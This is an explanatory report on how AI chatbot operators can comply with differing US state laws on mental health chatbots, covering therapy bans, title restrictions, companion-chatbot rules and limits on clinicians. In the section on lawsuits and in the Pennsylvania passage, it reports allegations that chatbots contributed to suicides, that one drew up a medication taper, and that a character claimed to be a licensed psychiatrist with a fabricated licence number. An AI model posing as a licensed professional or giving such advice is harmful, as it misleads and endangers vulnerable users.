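# How AI chatbots can comply with differing US state laws on mental health

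## Why one chatbot faces many state laws

Since 2025, US states have been passing laws on what AI chatbots may do when people bring them mental health problems. Illinois and Nevada have banned the use of AI to treat mental health, while Utah permits therapy chatbots if they protect users' health information and disclose that they are not human, as Shastri (2025) reported in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least once every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The company that makes a chatbot available to users, called its operator, usually offers one product nationwide, so it may have different legal obligations to users in Chicago, Salt Lake City and Buffalo.

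### What a chatbot product consists of

A chatbot runs on a model, a trained AI system that takes in text and produces a reply. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so many operators rent one from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Before the user's first message, the operator gives the model written instructions called a system prompt, which is normally hidden from the user. The prompt might set a tone, give the model a character to play or tell it to avoid questions about medication.

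The model runs within conventional software that includes the app or website, user accounts and stored conversations. Many products also have a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages, for example as showing suicide risk, so that other software can act on the label. The software around the model can display a notice, show a crisis number or block access to the app, regardless of what the model would write.

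Retraining a model is slow and changes its behaviour for every user. The system prompt and surrounding software can vary between users, so they are the main way an operator can make a chatbot behave differently in Illinois than in Utah.

### General-purpose, companion and mental health chatbots

Lawmakers and researchers sort these products into three kinds. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, helps with almost any task, from writing code to planning a holiday, and people may also use it for emotional support.

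A companion chatbot maintains a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Definitions vary by statute, but MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a common core in which the system remembers earlier exchanges and the user's preferences, and keeps up a discussion of the user's personal life or emotional well-being. Several states also test whether the chatbot asks personal or emotional questions unprompted. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, is the best-known example.

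A mental health chatbot is one designed or marketed to help with mental health. The most careful example is Therabot, which a team based at Dartmouth College built to treat people with diagnosed anxiety, depression or eating disorders. In March 2025 the team published the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. Shastri reports that after eight weeks, users had meaningfully lower symptom levels than people who had not used it. A human monitored every interaction and stepped in when a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence, so the result reflects both the chatbot and its human supervision. In late 2025 Therabot was still in testing and not generally available to the public.

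The same underlying model can power all three kinds of product. They differ in their system prompts, software and advertising, and an operator can change any of these in an afternoon. Earkick, a chatbot start-up, at first avoided the word "therapist". After users wrote the word in their reviews, the company adopted it so that the app would show up in searches. In September 2025 it dropped therapy and medical terms, changing "empathetic AI counselor" on its website to "chatbot for self care".

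People also use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 US adults who already used chatbots at least weekly for their emotional well-being. Recruitment was open to users of both purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots, but every participant used the general-purpose kind. Most had started using it for work or school and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. A sample of 18 cannot show how common this is, but it shows how people can come to confide in a product that was not marketed for that purpose. Many of the first state laws do not cover such products.

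### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

One in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship, according to a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). In the same survey, 49% of adults used chatbots for any purpose, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), so roughly a fifth of chatbot users turn to them for support. The share of adults who use chatbots for support is 20% among those under 30, 13% among those aged 30 to 49 and 2% among those 65 and older, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

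KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, reported a higher figure a few days later. In its poll of 1,343 adults, 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The difference comes largely from how the two surveys worded the question. KFF's figure includes people who looked up symptoms or compared treatments, whom Pew's wording would tend to leave out. When KFF asked who had talked through personal concerns with an AI as they might with a companion, 9% of adults said they had, close to Pew's one in ten.

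The use of chatbots for mental health advice appears to be spreading quickly among teenagers and young adults. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 had asked a chatbot for such advice, which corresponds to about 8.2 million people nationally. Of those who had, 42.8% did so at least monthly, and 63.3% had told nobody. McBain's team had found a rate of just over one in eight in February and March 2025, according to Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots*. The earlier survey asked about seeking help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous, so the two rates are not exactly comparable and the size of the increase is uncertain.

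Cost and scarcity of care explain part of the demand. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Among adults under 30 who had used AI for any health question, physical or mental, 38% said a major reason was that they lacked a regular provider or could not get an appointment, and 29% said a major reason was the cost of seeing a provider. One participant told Vecchione and colleagues that they could not afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate. People who receive care also use chatbots. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely to use them than those who had not.

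In KFF's poll, 85% of those who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, and 91.7% of the young users in the McBain survey rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. The wider public is more doubtful. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that 36% of adults think chatbots hurt people who use them for depression more than they help, while 17% think they help more. A third were unsure. Adults under 30, the heaviest users, were also the most likely to see harm in using chatbots for loneliness (49%). These opinions help explain why legislators of both parties were drawn to the subject, but they cannot show whether anyone's health improved or worsened.

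### The deaths and the complaint about unlicensed practice

The laws respond to two separate grievances, one of which came from bereaved families. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking with one of its characters, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders. Families in other states brought similar cases. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, so no court will decide in those cases whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

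OpenAI has faced a longer series of suits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company over his suicide, and others followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's allegation that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five complaints from private plaintiffs and eight from state attorneys general that week. These are allegations, and it is hard to prove that a conversation caused a suicide, but legislatures did not need that proof to act.

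Lawmakers have most often responded to the deaths by requiring a referral to 988, the number of the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline since July 2022. Anyone in the United States can call, text or chat online with a trained counsellor there. According to MultiState, every companion chatbot law in force or enacted by mid-2026 requires operators to make reasonable efforts to refer users to the lifeline or a similar service when they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

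The other grievance came from therapists' associations. The law requires people to have a licence to offer therapy, and the associations objected that software was doing the same work without one. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills through his affiliation with the National Association of Social Workers, told Shastri that offering a bot to people with serious mental health problems was no answer to a shortage of therapists. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that licenses professionals, said, "Therapy is more than just word exchanges." He said it takes empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, none of which AI can yet truly replicate.

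Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who leads the Therabot research, accepts much of the worry about commercial apps and has called for greater caution. But he objects that Illinois gave developers no clear way to submit evidence that a product is safe and effective, at a time when the existing system is failing many patients. The disagreement is partly about what to compare a chatbot with. It looks like a poor and unaccountable replacement for a competent therapist, but many of its users would otherwise have had no therapist.

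The licensing argument has since been made outside mental health. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence by drawing up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

### Why the rules come from the states

The US Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. These include the general power to protect residents' health and safety, which covers licensing the health professions. In 1889, in *Dent v. West Virginia*, the Supreme Court upheld a state law that barred people from practising medicine without a state certificate, and the states have run licensing since.

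States license psychologists, clinical social workers and mental health counsellors. Applicants typically need a graduate degree, supervised practice and a pass in an examination. A state board oversees licence holders and can suspend or revoke their licences for misconduct. The board's authority applies only within its state, so a therapist licensed in Ohio generally needs further permission to treat a patient in Michigan. This system does not fit chatbots, which have no degrees or licences, so a state that wants to control AI therapy must write rules for the companies that offer it or the professionals who use it.

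States also have the power to protect consumers. Each has a law against deceptive or unfair business practices, which its attorney general can enforce. A legislature can use this power to regulate companion chatbots that are not presented as treatment.

Congress could pass a national law, since a chatbot sold across state lines is interstate commerce, but no federal statute governs AI therapy. Federal agencies have taken limited steps under their existing powers. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, opened inquiries into seven companies about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, scheduled an advisory committee meeting for that November to review mental health devices that use generative AI. Neither step set a nationwide rule for chatbot operators.

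### From the first laws to the wave of 2026

In 2025, Utah, Nevada and Illinois passed the first laws on AI therapy, and New York, Maine and California passed laws on companion chatbots or on disclosing that a chatbot is not human. Legislatures considered far more bills the next year. By August 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), kept by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, covered 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals. Most bills fail, and a few are vetoed, as one was in Arizona, but the tracker lists sixteen enacted measures in fifteen states. It omits the two strictest rules on therapy, the Illinois and Nevada bans, apparently because it covers only laws that explicitly define or single out chatbots, so at least seventeen states have relevant laws. Gluck and Fryc also warn that definitions of "chatbot" differ widely, so similar systems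 may face different requirements from state to state.

Operators responded to the same Illinois law in opposite ways in 2025. Earkick's chief executive called parts of it "very muddy" and left the app available in the state. The maker of Ash, an AI therapy app, immediately blocked the app there. In a message to people in Illinois who downloaded Ash, the company urged them to write to their legislators, arguing that the state had banned Ash but left unregulated chatbots alone.

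## Which products and users each law covers

Eighteen states have passed at least 21 laws on chatbots that people use for companionship or mental health. An AI therapy ban forbids offering AI built to provide therapy, or offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. A title restriction forbids claims that an AI system is a therapist or other licensed professional. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots under set conditions, and the remaining laws regulate companion chatbots.

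| State | Bill | Type | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AB 406 | Therapy ban and title restriction | July 1, 2025 |
| Illinois | HB 1806 | Therapy ban | August 1, 2025 |
| Vermont | H.816 | Therapy ban | June 17, 2026 |
| Rhode Island | S 2197 | Therapy ban | June 22, 2026 |
| Maine | LD 2082 | Therapy ban | July 29, 2026 |
| Tennessee | SB 1580 | Title restriction | July 1, 2026 |
| Colorado | HB 26-1195 | Title restriction and limits on professionals | August 12, 2026 |
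| Utah | HB 452 | Mental health chatbot rules | May 7, 2025 |
| New York | S 3008C | Companion chatbot rules | November 5, 2025 |
| California | SB 243 | Companion chatbot rules | January 1, 2026 |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | Companion chatbot rules | In force by September 2026 |
| Colorado | HB 26-1263 | Companion chatbot rules | January 1, 2027 |
| New York | S 9008C | Companion chatbot rules (age checks and children) | January 1, 2027 |
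| Oregon | SB 1546 | Companion chatbot rules | January 1, 2027 |
| Rhode Island | S 2195 | Companion chatbot rules | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington | HB 2225 | Companion chatbot rules | January 1, 2027 |
| Georgia | SB 540 | Companion chatbot rules | July 1, 2027 |
| Idaho | SB 1297 | Companion chatbot rules | July 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Companion chatbot rules | 2027 (other parts of the act vary) |
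| Iowa | SF 2417 | Companion chatbot rules | 2027 |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | Companion chatbot rules | 2027 |

Eleven of these laws were in force in early December 2026, and at least five more take effect on January 1, 2027.

Published summaries disagree on some effective dates. The law firm Orrick gives July 14, 2026, for Maine's therapy ban, but the Maine Hospital Association (2026) reports that the session's non-emergency laws took effect on July 29. For Connecticut's broad online safety act, Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) says only that dates vary by provision. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, say its companion rules take effect in 2027. The Illinois act names no date. It took effect when the governor signed it on August 1, 2025, as Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* records.

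A few other measures affect the same products. Maine's 2025 disclosure law, LD 1727, applies to any chatbot that is used in consumer transactions and could deceive a "reasonable consumer" into thinking it is a person, according to Verrill's *Maine Law Now Requires Limited Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). In October 2026, New York went further than its earlier laws in restricting how companion chatbots behave with children, according to the Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). More laws may follow. By November, the tracker kept by Gluck and Fryc covered about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, up from 98 in August.

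### Why counts of "ban" states differ

Published lists name six, seven or eight states, but they use different criteria. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, names Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, published by an app maker, finds six states with laws aimed at AI therapy but classes only four of the laws as bans. Tobey and colleagues name eight states with laws devoted to mental health chatbots. Their list and Moen's both include Utah, which permits such chatbots.

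Tennessee's law forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising that it "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (quoted in LexBlog, 2026). A company that makes no such claim can offer the same software.

Colorado's law is harder to classify because the bill changed in the legislature. The introduced version barred any person or company from offering psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional provided it. The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), drops that rule. It limits how licensed professionals may use AI and forbids anyone from representing that an AI system provides psychotherapy. Representative Gretchen Rydin, one of the bill's sponsors, described the law to Digital Health Insights as "prohibiting the use of AI to independently provide therapy to a patient". That is a fair description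 of the rule for professionals, but a company with no clinicians can violate the act only by representing that an AI system provides psychotherapy.

Maine has enacted a ban. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it bars any person from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Moen's page omits Maine, probably because it lists only laws that Moen could read on an official site. Only Tobey and colleagues list Delaware, and they give no bill number or date for it.

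Five states have a ban as defined above: Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont. California nearly joined them. Senator Steve Padilla's bill would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*. Moen records that it was vetoed.

### What counts as AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" is broad and could cover a chatbot that helps someone worry less. But "provided to" suggests that improving mental health must be the purpose of the service, not just a side effect. That reading would exclude most general-purpose chatbots, though the act does not mention them.

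The act exempts self-help materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer" therapy. Because the act treats any service meant to improve mental health as therapy, a chatbot advertised as relieving anxiety may not qualify for this exemption, even if its operator argues that it is an interactive self-help book. The act also exempts peer support and religious counselling, but a chatbot can't provide either under the act, because peer support must come from "individuals with lived experience" and religious counselling from clergy or other religious leaders.

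Rhode Island copied much of this structure but defined the covered services more narrowly. Its *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) covers services provided to "diagnose or treat" and omits "improve". A company that promises only better mood or sleep from its chatbot therefore has a stronger argument in Rhode Island than in Illinois that the ban doesn't apply.

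The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) covers services that "address" mental health, but only those delivered through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". A therapeutic decision is the final clinical determination about a diagnosis or course of treatment. Read literally, the definition requires both communications and decisions, so a chatbot that only listens and reassures might fall outside it. But Vermont has no general exception for self-help material, and its definition of therapeutic communication includes reassurance offered as clinical support.

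Nevada's test concerns how the company built the system. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies from making available a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. Such care means diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illnesses or emotional or behavioural disorders. A general-purpose model does not meet this test just because it answers a question about panic attacks well. The same model might meet it if an operator's system prompt tells it to run a course of therapy for panic disorder, although the act does not specify whether written instructions count as programming.

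Nevada also has a self-help exception, which covers "products" as well as literature, but it protects only advertisements and statements about them. It does not expressly permit a company to operate a system that the programming test forbids.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot by two conditions. The chatbot must use generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. In addition, either its supplier represents, or "a reasonable person would believe", that it can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition. Because of this reasonable-person test, an operator cannot escape the law just by avoiding the word "therapy". The definition excludes software that only delivers scripted output, such as guided meditations,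 or that only matches people with human therapists.

Colorado has the broadest exception for wellness products. Its title restriction does not apply to tools for coaching, journaling, mood monitoring, breathing exercises and similar purposes, as long as they clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care and do not diagnose or treat disorders. The self-help exceptions in Illinois and Nevada contain no such list, so operators there can be less sure that a wellness product is exempt.

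The states also differ on products that the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed. Rhode Island exempts any AI tool that the agency has cleared. Vermont lets professionals use a cleared product if they prescribe or recommend it and review the services it provides. Colorado exempts products authorised to deliver behavioural health interventions, but only if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, so an effective treatment would not qualify. Illinois and Nevada have no exception for cleared products. Therabot's lead researcher complained about this gap in Illinois, where good trial results would not by themselves make the product lawful to offer.

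The laws also differ in who is responsible for complying. Tennessee's rule applies to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system, so a model developer can break it through its own advertising. Nevada's applies to anyone who "operates or provides" one, which could cover both the start-up that sells an app and the developer that supplies its model. Vermont's offering ban applies to a "corporation or entity", while Illinois's law also covers individuals.

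### What counts as a companion chatbot

Most companion laws cover chatbots that sustain a relationship with the user. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The operator does not have to intend a relationship. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and asks about it the next week probably has the required ability, even if the user mostly uses it for spreadsheets.

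Rhode Island's companion law has a narrower test. According to *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (Grady, LaMaster and Hopkins, 2026), it covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A chatbot that retains information but never raises personal subjects might not be covered. The law also exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot could cite its advertising to claim that exemption.

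The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply even if a chatbot does not form a relationship with its users. Tobey and colleagues report that these laws cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. General-purpose chatbots do this, with or without memory, so the term "companion chatbot law" can mislead their operators.

Exceptions then remove some products from these broad definitions. Every companion law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots for business purposes or other narrow uses, according to Tobey and colleagues. Washington's exceptions show how limited these can be:

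- A customer service bot is exempt only if it does not both sustain a relationship and produce replies likely to stir emotion.
- A video game character is exempt if it can discuss only the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- A stand-alone smart speaker is exempt if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces emotional replies.
- A school tool is exempt if its designers built it solely for specific curriculum goals and it does not offer open-ended companionship.

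Most of these exceptions depend on what the software can do. A game studio could lose its exemption by releasing an update that replaces a character's fixed script with an open-ended model. Operators therefore need to recheck whether a law covers their product whenever the product or the law changes.

McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were seeking safety rules worded to exempt some of their key products. Such lobbying is one reason bills that respond to similar deaths have different definitions.

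### Whether presence or residence counts

A law's reach also depends on how it describes location, and in four states the relevant phrase doesn't mention residents. Illinois and Rhode Island forbid offering AI therapy "to the public in this State". Nevada's ban applies to systems available for use by "a person in this State". Washington defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot available to "users in this state".

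Only Utah's definition expressly settles whether a user's location or residence determines coverage. It defines a "Utah user" as an individual "located in the state at the time" that the person accesses or uses the chatbot. This includes visitors, such as a Chicago resident changing planes in Salt Lake City, but not Utah residents while they are out of state.

Presence is also the more natural reading of the other three phrases. A tourist in Las Vegas is "a person in this State", wherever they live. A Nevada resident spending the month in Oregon is harder to describe that way. An operator that relies on billing addresses would place both people in the wrong state, so it needs a way to find out where users are when they open the app.

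The Vermont text and the introduced version of Maine's bill use only the phrase "to the public". Vermont's statement of purpose refers to people "seeking mental health services in Vermont", which again suggests that users must be in the state to be covered. Washington's definition of an operator includes the words "in this state", but its definition of a user has no geographical limit. Read literally, the law might require a company with one user in Seattle to give the same notices to a user in Miami. Courts often presume that a state legislature does not mean to regulate conduct elsewhere, so the duty more likely applies only to users in Washington.

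### Three products in four states

Three hypothetical products show how the laws' definitions differ. The first is a general-purpose chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and whose operator advertises it for everyday tasks. The second is a companion app that offers invented characters as friends and makes no health claims. The third is an AI anxiety coach that teaches breathing and thought exercises in open-ended conversation over several weeks. Its advertising promises to help users manage anxiety, and no licensed professional takes part.

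| Product | Illinois therapy ban | Nevada therapy ban | Utah mental health chatbot rules | Washington companion rules, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear | Probably covered |
| Companion app | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Anxiety coach | Probably covered | Covered if built to treat or prevent a disorder | Covered | Probably covered |

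Regulators or courts could read some of these definitions differently. The laws differ most on the anxiety coach. Its stated purpose is to improve mental health, so Illinois probably forbids the operator to offer it. Utah allows it if the operator follows the state's rules on disclosure, advertising and data. In Nevada, the answer depends on whether the coach is specifically programmed to treat or prevent an anxiety disorder or only to help with ordinary worry. Its design documents might show this better than its advertisements.

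Neither therapy ban clearly covers the companion app, even though users may confide in it more than they would in the coach. However, if the operator adds a character called a counsellor, Nevada's title restriction applies, because it expressly covers any "avatar or embodiment" of the system. Washington regulates the app with or without such a character.

General-purpose chatbots are the hardest to classify. In Utah, a regulator could argue that a reasonable person would believe such a chatbot can help manage a mental health condition, and could cite KFF's poll on how many adults already use AI this way. The operator could reply that the chatbot's conversations, as a whole, do not resemble confidential sessions with a therapist. The statute does not specify whether to judge the product as a whole or the particular conversation.

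Whether Washington's law covers the chatbot depends on its memory. If the operator turned memory off so that each conversation started afresh, it would have a better case that the law does not apply. The same change would not help in Nebraska once its law takes effect, because that law covers products that simulate conversation. In Rhode Island, the chatbot might fall outside the companion law even with memory on, if the operator can show that it designed and marketed the product primarily for efficiency or research.

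## Bans on AI therapy and on claiming to be a therapist

Manatt Health reports that legislatures drew heavily on Illinois's 2025 act when they wrote their 2026 laws on AI in therapy. The act restricts who may offer therapy to the public and what licensed therapists may hand over to AI. The limits on therapists also prevent operators from selling a therapy chatbot supervised by a therapist.

### The Illinois act

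In Illinois, nobody may offer, advertise or provide therapy to the public unless a licensed professional carries it out. The ban applies to companies as well as individuals, and it expressly covers therapy delivered by online AI. An advertisement can break this law even if nobody in Illinois uses the chatbot.

The Illinois act defines a licensed professional as someone with a valid Illinois licence to provide therapy. It lists psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, addiction counsellors, music therapists and psychiatric nurses, then adds any other authorised professional "except for a physician". Psychiatrists are physicians, so the act's limits on AI, which bind only licensed professionals, appear not to cover them. But read literally, the act also forbids anyone outside the definition to offer therapy at all. The legislature is very unlikely to have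 meant to stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, and a court would probably not read the act that way.

Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, as long as they keep full responsibility for its output and its use of data. Administrative support means scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress and finding referrals. Professionals who record or transcribe a session for the AI to work on must first give the client written notice of the tool and its purpose, and get written consent, which the client can withdraw later. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

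The act then names four things that a licensed professional may not let AI do:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

A professional's approval can make an AI-drafted treatment plan lawful, but not the other three items. If an operator hired an Illinois psychologist to read every conversation and correct the chatbot's mistakes, the chatbot would still be interacting directly with clients, and the psychologist would be breaking the act by allowing it. The Therabot team used much the same arrangement in its trial.

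The rule on detecting emotions could also restrict safety tools. A clinic might want a classifier to scan clients' messages between appointments and alert the therapist to signs of suicide risk. Suicidal intent is arguably a mental state, so a therapist who used the classifier might violate the act, even though companion chatbot laws in other states require operators to look for the same signs.

### When empathy counts as therapy

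The act's definition of therapeutic communication includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress", which a general-purpose chatbot does whenever it replies kindly to a message about a divorce. But the definition covers only interactions "conducted in a clinical or professional setting" and intended to diagnose, treat or address a mental, emotional or behavioural health concern.

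The reference to a professional setting seems to exclude ordinary use of ChatGPT or Claude, because a person typing on a phone at home is not in a clinic. However, the Illinois General Assembly did not define the setting, and a therapist who works by video may have no clinic either. A regulator could argue that an app creates a professional setting if it presents itself as a practice, with intake forms, weekly sessions and a treatment plan. Most general-purpose chatbots have none of these by default, although some let users build characters that have them.

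The phrase also has a narrower effect than it first appears to, because the act uses "therapeutic communication" only to limit licensed professionals. Whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public depends on the separate definition of therapy services, which is based on the purpose of the service and mentions no setting. The operator of a chatbot sold as therapy therefore cannot avoid the ban by arguing that people use it at home. For the same reason, a warm reply alone does not make a general-purpose chatbot a therapy service.

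The act is harder to apply when a counsellor tells a client to talk to a general-purpose chatbot between sessions. The advice is part of the treatment, so the client's conversations with the chatbot might count as taking place in a professional setting. The act does not settle whether giving this advice counts as allowing AI to conduct therapeutic communication.

### Claims and programming in Nevada and Tennessee

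Nevada prohibits companies that operate or provide an AI system from stating or implying that the system can provide professional mental health care, that users can get such care by talking to it, or that it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or similar professional. The ban covers the company's own statements and any that it "knowingly" causes or programs the system to make. An operator whose system prompt tells the model to pose as a licensed therapist plainly breaks it. If the model takes on the role only because a user asked, the state would have to show that the operator knowingly caused the claim, which becomes easier once users have complained.

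Nevada also restricts clinicians' use of AI more than Illinois does. Clinicians may not use it in connection with direct patient care. They may use it only for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes, and must check the accuracy of any report it generates from those notes. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. The legislature evidently expected Nevadans to keep using AI to seek relief from mental health conditions, because the act also orders the state's health division to publish recommended practices for people who do.

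Tennessee's law regulates only advertising and public claims and sets no limits on clinicians. It defines AI broadly, as systems capable of functions "generally associated with human intelligence", and uses the existing state-law definition of "qualified mental health professional", according to Healthcare Law Insights (2026).

The Tennessee law is less clear about claims that a chatbot makes in conversation. A summary on the Tennessee Department of Health website describes the bill, as introduced, as banning systems that represent themselves as professionals. The enacted wording, which LexBlog quotes, instead restricts what the developer or deployer represents "to the public". A company could argue that a character's claim to be a professional in a private chat is not the company's public statement. That argument is weaker in Nevada, where the law expressly covers statements by the system.

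Companion chatbot laws in Colorado, Georgia and Idaho, all due to take effect in 2027, also forbid chatbots to represent themselves as mental health care providers, according to Manatt Health. Pennsylvania has no AI therapy law, but in May 2026 it sued the maker of Character.AI under an older statute, its Medical Practice Act, alleging that a character had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fabricated licence number.

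### The 2026 laws in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont

Colorado and Maine closely follow Illinois in how they let clinicians use AI. Manatt Health reports that licensed professionals in both states may use AI only for administrative and supplementary purposes. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or produce treatment plans without review.

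Before a client in Maine consents to the use of AI on a recorded session, the clinician must explain how the tool will store and retain the data, whether the data will be used to train AI, and how it will be deleted when treatment ends. Colorado requires written consent before AI records or transcribes a session. It also bars public and private insurers from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system performs, though an operator there can still charge users directly for a wellness chatbot.

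According to Manatt Health, Rhode Island's consent rule explicitly includes AI companions and tools "designed to simulate emotional attachment". Therapists must tell clients in writing and get their consent before using these tools to help with supplementary support or therapeutic communication in a session they record or transcribe. This suggests that the legislature expected such tools to have some part in therapeutic communication, whereas Illinois bans AI from conducting it with clients.

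Vermont's act restricts clinicians' use of AI the least. They may use any AI tool that complies with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, if they review and approve the mental health services involved. The act does not list forbidden tasks or expressly bar AI from talking with patients. It also does not specify whether clinicians must approve each reply before the patient sees it or can review the conversation afterwards. If they must approve each reply, a supervised chatbot would save them little time.

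| State | Can AI conduct therapeutic conversations under a clinician? | Can AI draft treatment plans? | Consent rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No | Yes, with review | Written, for recorded or transcribed sessions |
| Nevada | No | Probably not | None in the act |
| Colorado | No | Yes, with review | Written, for recorded or transcribed sessions |
| Maine | No | Yes, with review | After written notice, for recorded or transcribed sessions |
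| Vermont | Possibly, with review | Yes, with review | None in the act |

Vermont also exempts services in a study approved by a privacy board or by an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people. A company can therefore lawfully test a therapy chatbot in an approved study, use the results to seek clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, and, once the chatbot is cleared, rely on clinicians to prescribe or recommend it under the exception for federally cleared software. Illinois has no express exception for research, though a researcher there could argue that the participants in a closed trial are not "the public".

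Vermont's rules for clinicians may soon change. The state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council must report to the legislature by January 15, 2027, with recommendations on how mental health professionals should use AI.

### California's title law and the vetoed bill

California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, applies the state's existing protections for professional titles across health care to companies that develop or deploy AI. It covers both advertising and the way the system behaves, so a chatbot may not introduce itself as a psychologist. A company also may not imply that a licensed human is giving advice when the advice comes from AI. The law does not stop a chatbot that claims no professional title from giving the same advice.

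*SB 903* (2026), an April bill analysis by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, records concerns that platforms were still offering chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors and psychologists, despite recent legislation. The bill, by Senator Steve Padilla, would have forbidden anyone to advertise or claim to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot.

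The final bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), borrowed its title and structure from Illinois but was more flexible. It would have let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate with patients, with a licensed professional's review and approval. Software that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared for therapeutic conversations could have held them without that approval. The bill kept the phrase "clinical or professional setting" but dropped empathy from its examples of therapeutic communication, and it excluded general wellness guidance. It also protected clinicians from discipline for faults they could not control in AI tools that their employers made them use.

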